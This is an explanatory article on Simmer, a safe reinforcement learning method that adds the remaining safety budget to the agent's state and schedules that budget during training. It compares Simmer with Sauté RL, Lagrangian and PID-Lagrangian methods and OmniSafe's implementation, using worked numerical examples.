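# Simmer: scheduling the safety budget in reinforcement learning

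## Constrained reinforcement learning and the remaining safety budget

Simmer is a method for making reinforcement learning safer during training. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Some environments also give the agent penalty points for unsafe behaviour, and the designer sets a limit on the total. Simmer adds the number of points left before that limit to what the agent observes at every step. It also changes the limit during training, usually from strict to loose.

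Aivar Sootla, Alexander Cowen-Rivers, Jun Wang and Haitham Bou Ammar described the method in their 2022 NeurIPS paper, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*. Sootla and Cowen-Rivers worked at Huawei R&D UK, where Bou Ammar also held a post, and Wang was at University College London. A preprint of the paper is titled *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*.

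Simmer shows the agent its remaining safety budget and also schedules that budget. The first can be done without the second, so each needs its own justification. The theory of constrained problems supports showing the agent its remaining budget, but the support is strong for one kind of constraint and much weaker for the other.

### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. An episode is a run of $T$ steps. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

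Alongside the reward, the environment charges a safety cost $l_t \ge 0$, for instance one unit for every step a robot spends in a hazard zone. The safety budget $d$ is the total safety cost allowed in one episode. A discount factor $\gamma_l$, between 0 and 1, can make later costs count for less, so the episode's total is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_l^t\, l_t .$$

With $\gamma_l = 1$ this is the plain sum.

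Both the environment and the policy can be random, so $C$ can vary from episode to episode, and staying within the budget can be defined in more than one way. An average constraint requires $\mathbb{E}(C) \le d$. An almost-sure constraint requires $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$, which means that every episode must comply, apart from a set with probability zero. If $C$ is 0 in half of a policy's episodes and 50 in the other half, the policy satisfies an average constraint with $d = 25$ but exceeds that budget in half of its episodes. In *Sauté RL*, an earlier paper from the same group, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give landing an aircraft as a case where even a 99% success rate may not be good enough. Other constraints fall between these two, such as a limit on the mean of $C$ over the worst few per cent of episodes, but Simmer deals only with the average and almost-sure versions.

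### Putting a price on cost

The usual treatment of an average constraint turns the budget into a price. A Lagrangian method looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}(C) - d\big),$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor for rewards and $\lambda$ is the multiplier, the price of one unit of safety cost. Take a fixed policy. If its mean cost is within the budget, the inner minimum sits at $\lambda = 0$ and the policy keeps its full reward. If its mean cost exceeds the budget, a larger $\lambda$ always makes the expression smaller, and the minimum runs off to minus infinity. No policy that breaks the constraint can therefore win the outer maximisation.

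In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly. The algorithm improves the policy for a while at the current price, measures the mean episode cost $\hat{C}_k$ over the latest batch of episodes, and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{C}_k - d)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and a budget of 25, a batch that averages 35 raises the multiplier by 0.1, and one that averages 15 lowers it by the same amount, though never below zero. PID-Lagrangian, which Simmer's main experiments build on, replaces this rule with a more responsive controller.

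The update is weak on safety during training because it raises the penalty only after the agent has exceeded its safety budget. A better update would not remove the problem, because Simmer is meant for model-free learning, in which the agent has no model of its environment and learns only from its own steps. Suppose two environments differ only in the safety cost of entering one corridor. Until the agent goes in, it has the same experience in both and so behaves the same way in both. It will therefore either enter the corridor even where it is dangerous or stay out even where it is the best route. A positive budget allows a brief visit, but an untrained policy acts more or less at random and has not yet learned to leave before the budget runs out.

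Sootla and colleagues call it next to impossible for a model-free learner to avoid safety violations altogether, and aim for fewer. Methods that get close to zero violations typically rely on strong prior knowledge, such as a finite set of states, a partly known model of the environment or a safe policy to start from.

### The safety state

The Lagrangian agent described so far chooses its actions from $s_t$ alone. It may have spent nothing in this episode or it may have spent everything; unless the state happens to record the difference, it acts the same way. The remedy in both papers is to carry the account forward as one more variable, the safety state $z_t$:

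$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}.$$

When $\gamma_l = 1$, $z_t$ is the remaining part of the budget. Dividing by $\gamma_l$ matters only when later costs are discounted, because the remaining budget then covers more of them.

To see that the variable tracks the constraint exactly, multiply the update by $\gamma_l^{t+1}$:

$$\gamma_l^{t+1} z_{t+1} - \gamma_l^{t} z_t = -\gamma_l^t\, l_t .$$

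Now add these equations from $t = 0$ to $T-1$. Everything on the left cancels except the last term and the first, which leaves

$$\gamma_l^{T} z_T = d - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_l^t\, l_t = d - C .$$

Since $\gamma_l^T$ is positive, $z_T \ge 0$ exactly when $C \le d$, meaning the episode stayed within its budget. The almost-sure constraint becomes $\mathbb{P}(z_T \ge 0) = 1$, and the average constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}(z_T) \ge 0$.

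Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 25 and incurs a cost of 3, then a cost of 4. Without discounting, the safety state goes from 25 to 22 to 18. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$, it goes from 25 to $22/0.99 \approx 22.22$, and then to $(22.22 - 4)/0.99 \approx 18.41$. Calculating it directly gives the same value. The discounted cost is $3 + 0.99 \times 4 = 6.96$, which leaves 18.04, and $18.04/0.99^2 \approx 18.41$.

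The new value of $z$ depends only on the old value and on the current state and action, so the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ is itself a state of a Markov decision process. A programmer can therefore add $z$ in a wrapper around the environment and leave the learning algorithm nearly unchanged. Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 paper in classical control by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who included a limit on total control effort in the state of a system with known dynamics. Applying the idea to systems with unknown dynamics was new.

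### Sauté RL

Adding $z$ to the observation gives the agent information but no reason to act on it. Sauté RL (the name comes from "safety augmented") supplies the reason by changing the reward as well:

$$\hat{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -\Delta & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is a fixed penalty. Safety costs are never negative, so once $z$ has dropped below zero it stays there, and the agent collects $-\Delta$ at every step until the episode ends. The constraint has vanished from the problem. What is left is an ordinary reinforcement learning task that any standard algorithm can train on.

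How well this enforces the constraint depends on $\Delta$. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra units of reward but carries a 1% risk of exceeding the safety budget with 20 steps left. Ignoring discounting and the reward forgone, the expected penalty is $0.01 \times 20 \times \Delta = 0.2\Delta$. An agent trained with $\Delta = 10$ takes the shortcut, and an agent trained with $\Delta = 100$ does not. If the risk were one in a million, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 500,000 to deter the agent. A finite penalty can make violations unlikely, but their probability reaches zero only in the limit as $\Delta$ goes to infinity.

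Sootla and colleagues prove the matching limit result. They assume bounded and suitably continuous task costs, a compact set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously. As the penalty grows, the best achievable value then converges to the value of the problem with an infinite penalty. Any optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem that keeps its total cost finite also solves the almost-sure problem. The convergence result concerns values, however, and they concede that in some settings the policy learned with a large finite penalty may still be a poor approximation. Very large penalties also cause numerical problems. On a double pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000.

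### Two paths that cross

The Simmer paper motivates the safety state with a drawing of a robot that must cross a hazard zone to reach its goal. The robot can take a green path or a blue one, and either path stays within the safety budget if followed from start to finish. The paths cross midway, and a robot that switches from green to blue there exceeds the budget.

The drawing has no numbers, so suppose for illustration that the safety budget is 25. The green path uses 15 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the blue path uses 5 before and 15 after, so each uses 20 in total. Switching from green to blue at the crossing would use 30, and switching from blue to green would use 10.

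At the crossing, the robot's position is the same whichever way it came, but its safety state is 10 if it came by green and 20 if it came by blue. With 20 left, it can take either exit without exceeding its safety budget, but with 10 left it can take only the green one.

The example needs two further assumptions for the safety state to be useful. First, chance decides which first half the robot takes, each with probability one half, perhaps through a gust of wind or a varying start position. If the robot always took the same first half, it would always reach the second half having used the same amount of the safety budget, and it would have nothing to remember. Second, the green exit, which uses less of the budget, earns a reward of 4, while the blue exit earns 10. If the green exit also earned the higher reward, the robot could always take it.

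Under an almost-sure constraint, a robot that doesn't observe the safety state $z$ must now take the green exit every time, for a reward of 4. If it sometimes took the blue exit, it would sometimes do so after a green first half, spending 30 and exceeding the budget. A robot that observes $z$ takes the blue exit whenever it has 20 left and the green exit otherwise. It never overspends, and its average reward is 7.

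McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. They require that the running total of costs never exceed the budget, which for nonnegative costs is the almost-sure constraint. Policies that ignore past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps, because they must either be too cautious or risk a violation, like the robot at the crossing. An average-constrained method with a tightened budget can also produce an arbitrarily bad policy. The agent only needs to remember the total of its past costs. Once that total is part of the state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the theoretical case for the safety state is very strong for almost-sure constraints. However, finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, because the problem includes the knapsack problem (choosing which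 items to pack under a weight limit) as a special case.

Experiments roughly match the theory. When Sootla and colleagues removed the safety state from Sauté RL on the double pendulum, the agent acted cautiously, leaving much of its safety budget unused, and did worse at the task. Removing it did little harm on a single pendulum. They explain that all test episodes there began near the same position, so the amount of budget used at any given moment was nearly the same in every episode.

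### Do average constraints need the safety state?

Simmer recommends the safety state for average constraints too. The crossing is a good test of this recommendation. The table compares four ways of choosing the exit, with the first half still random.

| Choice at the crossing | Mean reward | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 4 | 15 | none |
| By remaining budget | 7 | 20 | none |
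| Coin flip | 7 | 20 | one in four |
| Always blue | 10 | 25 | one in two |

The coin-flipping robot has no memory. A quarter of its episodes cost 30, half cost 20 and a quarter cost 10, so its average cost is 20, which satisfies the average constraint. Its mean reward equals that of the robot that tracks its budget. The robot that always leaves by blue, also without memory, does better under this constraint, earning a reward of 10 at an average cost of exactly 25. An average constraint lets some episodes exceed the budget as long as others make up for it, and the safety state doesn't help a policy exploit that.

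The match between the coin-flipper and the budget-watcher is an instance of a theorem. The mean reward and mean cost of a policy depend only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, show that for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same average frequencies, under mild conditions. In each state, the memoryless policy chooses each action as often as the original policy chose it there overall. The budget-watcher leaves by blue half the time, so its memoryless copy flips a coin. The copy has the same mean reward and cost, but its individual episodes can differ from the original's, and an almost-sure constraint applies to individual episodes.

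With a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ and no discounting, the Lagrangian agent maximises the expected sum of $r_t - \lambda l_t$. The cost it has already incurred is the same for every action it might take next, so it doesn't affect the choice. At the crossing, the blue exit brings 6 more reward for 10 more cost, so the agent should take it whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6, no matter how it got there. Under an almost-sure constraint, past cost does affect the choice, because it determines how much more cost the agent can still incur.

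The agent may need to randomize. With a budget of 22, always taking the blue exit would exceed the budget on average. The best policy takes it 70% of the time, which gives a mean cost of 22 and a mean reward of 8.2. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with one constraint, an optimal policy needs to mix two actions in at most one state and can be deterministic everywhere else.

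Under average constraints, some memoryless, randomised policy is optimal, given certain conditions. McMahan and Zhu call this result well known and credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove a version for continuous states and actions. They assume a single discount factor for reward and constraints, a fixed distribution of starting states, compact action sets and some continuity. The starting distribution matters because, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the optimal policy changes with the starting distribution.

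Simmer's formulation falls outside the simplest version of the theorem because its episodes have a fixed length and it allows different discount factors for reward and cost. Neither difference makes the safety state necessary. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that with unequal discount factors, an optimal policy may have to change with time in the early steps but still does not depend on history. In episodes of fixed length, the mean cost is again a weighted sum of visit frequencies, now counted separately for each time step. The agent may therefore need to know the time step, but it does not need to know how much cost it has accumulated. A stronger case for the safety state may exist where the agent observes only part of the state, since these theorems assume it observes all of it and past costs might carry information about the rest.

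The Simmer paper varies in how strongly it claims that safe RL needs the safety state $z$. In the section on this question, Sootla and colleagues describe the safety state as "(at least) beneficial" in many average-constrained problems and allow that some do not need it. But in their conclusion they write, "We do not doubt that safety state augmentation is needed for effective safe RL," and argue that the optimal policy must depend on the safety state. They cite results from optimal control in which the best policy depends on the whole state, including $z$, but those results concern constraints on the final state in general. When the constraint is on the mean of an accumulated cost, and $z$ affects neither the reward nor the motion of the system, an optimal policy can ignore $z$. The conclusion is therefore too strong as a claim about what average constraints require.

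Simmer also makes a practical argument for the safety state, which the theorem doesn't refute. In many tasks safety costs are sparse, so the agent incurs none for long stretches and then runs into a hazard. Simmer argues that an algorithm without the safety state detects a violation only after the episode ends, whereas the safety state shows at every step how close a violation is. The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, but not that a neural network trained on noisy batches will find it. An extra input that separates low-cost episodes from high-cost ones could plausibly make the search easier or steadier.

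However, without discounting, $z$ changes only when the agent uses some of its safety budget, so it doesn't indicate whether a hazard is near. For example, a robot about to enter its first hazard of the episode observes a safety state of 25, the same value it would observe on open ground.

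## How Simmer changes the budget during training

The safety state starts every episode at the full budget, so changing the budget between episodes makes the agent's limit stricter or looser. Simmer treats the budget as a training setting. Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually produced smaller bursts of safety cost early in training, so they start with a strict budget and raise it towards the one the designer wants. They hypothesize that a policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that a small budget reduces the safety cost of learning this.

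That could happen in Sauté RL because the penalty starts once an episode's cost passes the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent learns to avoid behaviour that a budget of 25 would allow. Starting with a strict budget makes the burst smaller but does not eliminate it.

When the budget rises, the agent also keeps much of what it learned. Without discounting, an agent trained on a budget of 10 has encountered safety states from 10 downwards. If the budget becomes 15, only the values between 10 and 15 are new, and the agent returns to the range it trained on once it has used 5 units.

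### A choice of budget around a choice of policy

Sootla and colleagues write the method as two nested decisions. In epoch $k$, one round of data collection and learning, the inner learner works with a budget $d_k$ and tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_k\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{g}_k(z_T) \ge 0,\quad z_0 = d_k .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_k$ is an average over the epoch's episodes, and $\hat{g}_k$ summarises the budget left at the end of each. For an average constraint, $\hat{g}_k$ is the mean, and for an almost-sure constraint, it is the value from the worst episode. The learner takes a fixed number of gradient steps on this problem, whether or not this solves it.

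The outer chooser then changes the budget by an amount $u_k$ of at most $\delta d$ in either direction:

$$\max_{u_k \in [-\delta d,\, \delta d]} \; -\sum_k \max\big(0,\, -\hat{g}_k(z_T^{\text{target}})\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(d_k + u_k,\; d^{\text{start}},\; d^{\text{target}}\big).$$

The clip keeps the budget between its starting and target values, and $z_T^{\text{target}}$ measures the episode against the target budget. Suppose the target is 25, the current budget is 10 and the mean cost is 18. The agent has exceeded its current budget, but the outer objective counts no violation. A mean cost of 32 would count as a violation of 7.

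The formulation assumes a finite list of budgets that rise from the starting value to the target, with one epoch of learning at each. It also assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the list. If a robot's only route to its goal has a safety cost of 12, the robot can learn to avoid the goal under a starting budget of 10, and it may keep avoiding it after the budget reaches 15.

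The outer objective does not include reward. If stricter budgets do produce fewer violations, a chooser that maximised this objective would keep the budget at $d^{\text{start}}$ permanently, so the schedules themselves have to raise the budget.

Sootla and colleagues call an exact solution to the outer problem daunting, and their schedules use rules of thumb instead. The chooser observes the costs of each epoch but not the state of the learner's neural network, and the same budget can lead to different costs in different epochs because the policy keeps changing.

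### The fixed schedule

The simplest rule is to set the budgets in advance. In the experiments on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards, the budget starts at 10 and rises by 5 every 200 epochs until it reaches the target of 25. An epoch in the main tasks lasts 53,248 steps, so the robot trains for about 10.6 million steps at each budget and reaches the target budget after about 32 million. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces sample efficiency, since the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies to get the last one.

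A fixed schedule also can't respond to the agent's costs. If the agent is still exceeding a budget of 15 at epoch 400, the budget rises to 20 anyway. PI Simmer and Q Simmer are meant to fix this by raising the budget when costs are well below it and lowering it when costs are well above it. When costs are close to the budget, they may hold it steady or raise it slightly.

### PI Simmer

PI Simmer borrows the proportional-integral controller, a standard device in control engineering that corrects a system according to its current error and the sum of its past errors. The designer still supplies a schedule of reference budgets $d_k^{\text{ref}}$, but the controller decides how the actual budget moves. With $c_k$ for the cost observed in epoch $k$, the full algorithm is

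$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - c_k, \qquad w_k = (1-\tau)\,w_{k-1} + \tau e_k,$$

$$u_k^{\text{raw}} = K_p w_k + K_i \sum_{i=k-T_i}^{k} w_i + K_{aw}\big(u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}\big),$$

$$u_k = \text{clip}\big(u_k^{\text{raw}},\, -\delta d,\, \delta d\big), \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + u_k .$$

The error $e_k$ is positive when the agent used less than the reference budget. The next formula, a low-pass filter, blends the new error with the old ones so that the controller responds more to trends than to single epochs. A $\tau$ of 1 means no smoothing. The raw adjustment is the sum of a proportional term, an integral term over a window of recent epochs, and an anti-windup term. The clip limits how much the budget can change in one epoch.

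Sootla and colleagues define the error in their text as the reference budget minus the cost, as above, but their algorithm subtracts $\hat{g}(z_T)$, where $z_T$ is the remaining budget. Only the definition that uses the cost matches the behavior they describe. Read literally, the algorithm would raise the budget after a serious violation. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 40, the remaining budget is $-15$, so the error would be $25 - (-15) = 40$.

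This example covers two epochs with $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.005$, the gains from the paper's pendulum experiments. It omits the filter and the anti-windup term. The reference and the starting budget are both 25, and the clip is wide enough to have no effect.

In the first epoch the cost is 20, so the error is 5. The proportional term is $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$ and the integral term is $0.005 \times 5 = 0.025$, so the budget rises by 0.075 to 25.075. In the second epoch the cost is 40, so the error is $-15$ and the proportional term is $-0.15$. The errors now sum to $-10$, so the integral term is $-0.05$, and the budget falls by 0.2 to 24.875.

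In the example, the budget also rises above the target. This violates a constraint of the outer problem, but the algorithm limits only the size of each step. A long run of episodes with low safety cost could therefore raise the budget well past 25 unless the programmer adds another clip.

The integral term adds momentum to the budget updates, so they grow while an error persists. Sootla and colleagues give the usual textbook reason for including it: a proportional controller's output vanishes along with the error, so it cannot hold the error at zero. That argument fits this update poorly because the output here is a change in the budget. An output of zero leaves the budget where it is, and the proportional term alone already accumulates past errors. If the cost were 40 in every epoch against a reference of 25, the proportional term alone would take 34 epochs to cut the budget by 5. With the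 integral term, the total cut would pass 5 in the tenth epoch, provided the window reaches back that far.

Momentum can cause a problem that engineers call windup. While the clip holds the actual step at its limit, the integral can keep growing, and the controller then responds slowly when the errors change sign. The anti-windup term counters this by multiplying the difference between the clipped and raw adjustments by $K_{aw}$ and adding the result to the next raw adjustment. For example, if the clip cut the last raw adjustment from $-3$ to $-1$, the difference is $+2$, and with $K_{aw} = 0.01$ the next raw adjustment gets $+0.02$.

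The ablations, in which Sootla and colleagues varied one setting at a time, favour a controller that notices violations quickly but responds gently:

- **Smoothing.** With $\tau$ at 0.001 or 0.005 the budget stayed near its schedule, but violations kept occurring, probably because the filter hid isolated ones from the controller. With $\tau$ at 0.995 or 1 they occurred less often, though the budget moved sharply early in training. The authors recommend starting with a large value.
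- **Proportional gain.** They compared 0, 0.005 and 0.01 and advise a small value, since the budget doesn't need drastic changes. Their other three ablations fixed this gain at 0.1, ten times the largest value compared here.
- **Integral gain.** Among 0.005, 0.01 and 0.04, large values moved the budget aggressively and later left the controller stuck at its limit, less able to react to violations.
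- **Anti-windup gain.** At zero, with an integral gain of 0.04, the adjustment stayed at its limit throughout and violations increased. Large values reduced that risk but weakened the integral term. The two gains therefore need tuning together.

### Q Simmer

PI Simmer requires the designer to specify when the reference budget should rise, whereas Q Simmer requires only the list of budgets and learns when to move along it. It uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of estimates, $Q(s, a)$, of the long-run value of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. The states are the budgets on the list, and the actions are to move down one place, stay, or move up one place. Moves that would leave the list are unavailable.

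After each epoch, the scheduler compares the current budget with $o$, the highest episode cost, which it first smooths with a filter like PI Simmer's. Its reward depends on the result and on the action:

| Cost compared with the budget | Lower | Stay | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above it by at least $\delta$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Within $\delta$ of it | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Below it by at least $\delta$ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

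Sootla and colleagues number the states from 0 to $K-1$ and write the comparison as $s - o$. This makes sense only if $s$ is the budget itself, because subtracting a cost of 24 from a state number of 2 would not give the scheduler a useful value.

The scheduler then updates the entry for the action it took, where $s'$ is the new budget and $l_r$ the learning rate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-l_r)\,Q(s,a) + l_r\Big(r + \max_b Q(s',b)\Big).$$

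Suppose the list is 10, 15, 20, 25, the current budget is 20 and all entries are zero. With the paper's settings of $\delta = 1$ and $l_r = 0.05$, a highest cost of 24 counts as unsafe. If the scheduler lowers the budget to 15, it earns a reward of 2, and the entry for lowering from 20 becomes $0.05 \times (2 + 0) = 0.1$. Staying at 20 would have earned $-1$ and changed the entry for staying to $-0.05$. The next time the budget is 20, lowering has the highest entry.

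With probability $\varepsilon = 0.95$, the scheduler takes the action with the highest entry in its table, and otherwise it picks at random. Textbooks normally use $\varepsilon$ for the probability of the *random* choice, so a reader who assumed that convention would build a scheduler that picks at random 95% of the time.

The update has no discount factor, so old rewards affect the scheduler's choices for a long time. Suppose the scheduler stays at one budget for 40 epochs and earns a reward of 1 each time, with the other entries at zero. The maximum in the update is the entry for staying, so that entry rises by 0.05 per epoch, from 0 to 2. If costs then jump above the budget, the entry falls by only 0.05 per epoch, so the scheduler will stay at that budget for about 40 more epochs, apart from random choices. A higher learning rate wouldn't shorten this delay, because it speeds up the rise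 as much as the fall. A discount factor would eventually stop the entry from growing.

The rewards can also favour alternating between budgets. If costs are well below the budget when it is 15 but well above it when it is 20, alternating between the two earns 2 every epoch, while staying at 15 earns 1. Sootla and colleagues saw oscillation between neighbouring budgets in their ablations. Large values of $\tau$ generally worked better, but the budget oscillated too often with no smoothing ($\tau = 1$). They also tried $\delta$ values of 0.1, 1 and 5, and advise choosing $\delta$ to avoid oscillation. They preferred the largest of the learning rates 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, suggesting that the scheduler needs to forget quickly while the policy keeps changing.

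### Two methods called Simmer

The name Simmer covers two rather different kinds of algorithm. PI Simmer and Q Simmer run on top of Sauté RL and aim to satisfy constraints almost surely. Simmer PID-Lagrangian, which aims to satisfy them on average, keeps PID-Lagrangian's adjustable penalty on cost, adds the safety state to the observation, and follows the fixed budget schedule from 10 to 25.

Sootla and colleagues developed the automatic schedulers for almost-sure constraints partly because the highest cost in a batch is simpler to estimate than the true average. They also suggest that the schedulers may be redundant for average constraints, at least in simple environments. The Safety Gym results for Simmer PID-Lagrangian are therefore not direct evidence about PI or Q control. The pendulum results for those controllers come from a method with no Lagrangian multiplier.

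The distinction matters for independent tests, many of which use ready-made code. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from Peking University. The library includes PPOSimmerPID, built on the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and a sister version built on the related algorithm TRPO. Despite the "PID" in its name, PPOSimmerPID is not Simmer PID-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues list it separately from the Lagrangian methods, and in the OmniSafe source code (2023) the Simmer component is a subclass of the Sauté one, so it inherits the Sauté RL penalty.

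### How OmniSafe's controller differs

OmniSafe's PPOSimmerPID is closest to PI Simmer, but it has no reference schedule. Its controller computes the error as the *current* budget minus the observed cost. Suppose the current budget is 15, the paper's schedule has reached 20 and the observed cost is 18. In PI Simmer, the error is $20 - 18 = +2$, so the proportional term raises the budget. In PPOSimmerPID, the error is $15 - 18 = -3$, so the proportional term lowers it.

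Without a schedule, the budget changes according to whether the agent stays within it. While costs stay below the current budget, the budget rises until it reaches an upper limit set by the user. If costs stay above the current budget, the budget falls, and each cut widens the gap between the two unless the agent also reduces its costs. The user sets the starting budget separately, so training begins strict only if that budget is below the upper limit.

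The "derivative" term in OmniSafe's controller is actually PI Simmer's anti-windup term. It multiplies its gain by the difference between the last actual adjustment and the last raw one, whereas a derivative term would respond to the change in the error from one epoch to the next. The code calculates the actual adjustment after applying both the step limit, which is 1 by default, and the limits on the budget itself. The correction therefore also works when the budget has reached its ceiling, a case the paper's formula doesn't handle. The integral covers the last ten smoothed errors.

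OmniSafe's smoothing weight, `polyak`, multiplies the old error, whereas the paper's $\tau$ multiplies the new one. A user who copied the paper's 0.995 into OmniSafe would therefore give the new error a weight of 0.005. This is equivalent to $\tau = 0.005$ in the paper, one of the values at which violations continued in the ablation. After a first error of $-15$, the paper's PI Simmer would use a smoothed error of $-14.925$, while OmniSafe would use $-0.075$.

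OmniSafe also changes what the agent observes by scaling the safety state to a fraction. After an explicit reset, the fraction starts at the current budget divided by the upper limit, but the step function inherited from OmniSafe's Sauté code divides each cost by the current budget. For example, if the current budget is 10 and the upper limit is 25, the fraction starts at 0.4 and, ignoring discounting, falls by 0.1 for each unit of cost, so it runs out after 4 units instead of 10.

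When an episode ends and the environment restarts automatically, the same inherited function sets the fraction to 1. The agent then gets its full 10 units, but its first observation is the same as it would be with a budget of 25. So the agent can't tell from the starting value of the safety state how strict the current budget is, as it can in the paper's version.

By default, the benchmark in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* runs for 10 million steps, split into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, and the published results use a cost limit of 25. In the main Safety Gym tasks, Simmer PID-Lagrangian trains for more than 10 million steps on its first budget of 10.

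## How Simmer relates to Lagrangian methods and other budget schedules

Simmer PID-Lagrangian adds a budget schedule to PID-Lagrangian, which already uses a controller to update the Lagrange multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) designed that controller in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* because the plain multiplier update tends to make costs swing above and below the budget during training.

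### Why the plain multiplier oscillates

The plain update adds a fraction of each batch's violation to the multiplier. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is therefore a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It keeps growing until the violations stop. The table shows how a multiplier that starts at zero changes over four batches of episodes, with a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01.

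| Mean cost of the batch | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, integral only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Multiplier with a proportional term | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With integral control alone, the multiplier is at its peak when the cost falls to the budget of 25, so it pushes the cost further down, to 15. The multiplier then falls while the cost is under budget, and reaches its minimum as the cost rises back through 25. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where the cost and the multiplier rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart.

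They also derive it from a simplified continuous problem, in which a learner with parameters $x$ minimises $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. If the multiplier grows at the rate $\alpha g(x)$, the parameters obey

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the learner back towards the constraint and $A$ acts as friction, so the learner overshoots and swings back when there is little friction. Adding a proportional term of strength $\beta$ to the multiplier changes the friction to $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$. The extra part is never negative in any direction, so it can damp the swings.

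The full rule, with $\hat{C}_k$ for the mean episode cost at iteration $k$, is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{C}_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\, \hat{C}_k - \hat{C}_{k-1}),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the plain method. The last row of the table uses the same costs with $K_P = 0.02$. There, the penalty peaks at the worst batch and is zero by the time the cost reaches 15.

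The derivative term responds only to rising costs. If the mean cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a budget of 25, the agent is still within budget, but the term adds $10K_D$ to the multiplier. In the robot experiments, it removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the other two fall to zero once the cost is steady at the budget, and the agent usually still needs a penalty to keep the cost there.

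A larger integral gain also removes the oscillations, but when Stooke and colleagues raised $K_I$ to 0.1 on a button-pressing task, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. A gain of 0.001 with a proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady and the reward high. In their robustness tests on four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral gains.

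### Controlling the price and controlling the budget

PID-Lagrangian keeps the safety budget fixed and adjusts the multiplier, which sets how heavily costs are penalized. PI Simmer adjusts the budget instead, and penalizes the agent only after it has used the budget up. When costs run too high, PID-Lagrangian raises the multiplier and PI Simmer lowers the budget, so both give the agent a stronger incentive to reduce costs.

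A Lagrange multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost, so if a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier also grows tenfold. Stooke and colleagues added a rescaling step to their method to deal with this. PI Simmer uses an error in units of cost to adjust a budget in the same units, so its gains don't need to change with the reward scale, although the fixed penalty in Sauté RL does.

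The proportional terms in PID-Lagrangian and PI Simmer also work differently. PID-Lagrangian computes the multiplier afresh at each iteration, whereas PI Simmer computes a change in the budget. These changes accumulate, so PI Simmer's proportional term acts like PID-Lagrangian's integral term. PI Simmer has no equivalent of PID-Lagrangian's proportional term, which applies a correction that disappears along with the error. PI Simmer's budget could therefore lag behind the costs much as a plain multiplier does, and its main protection against large swings is its small gains and the limit on each step.

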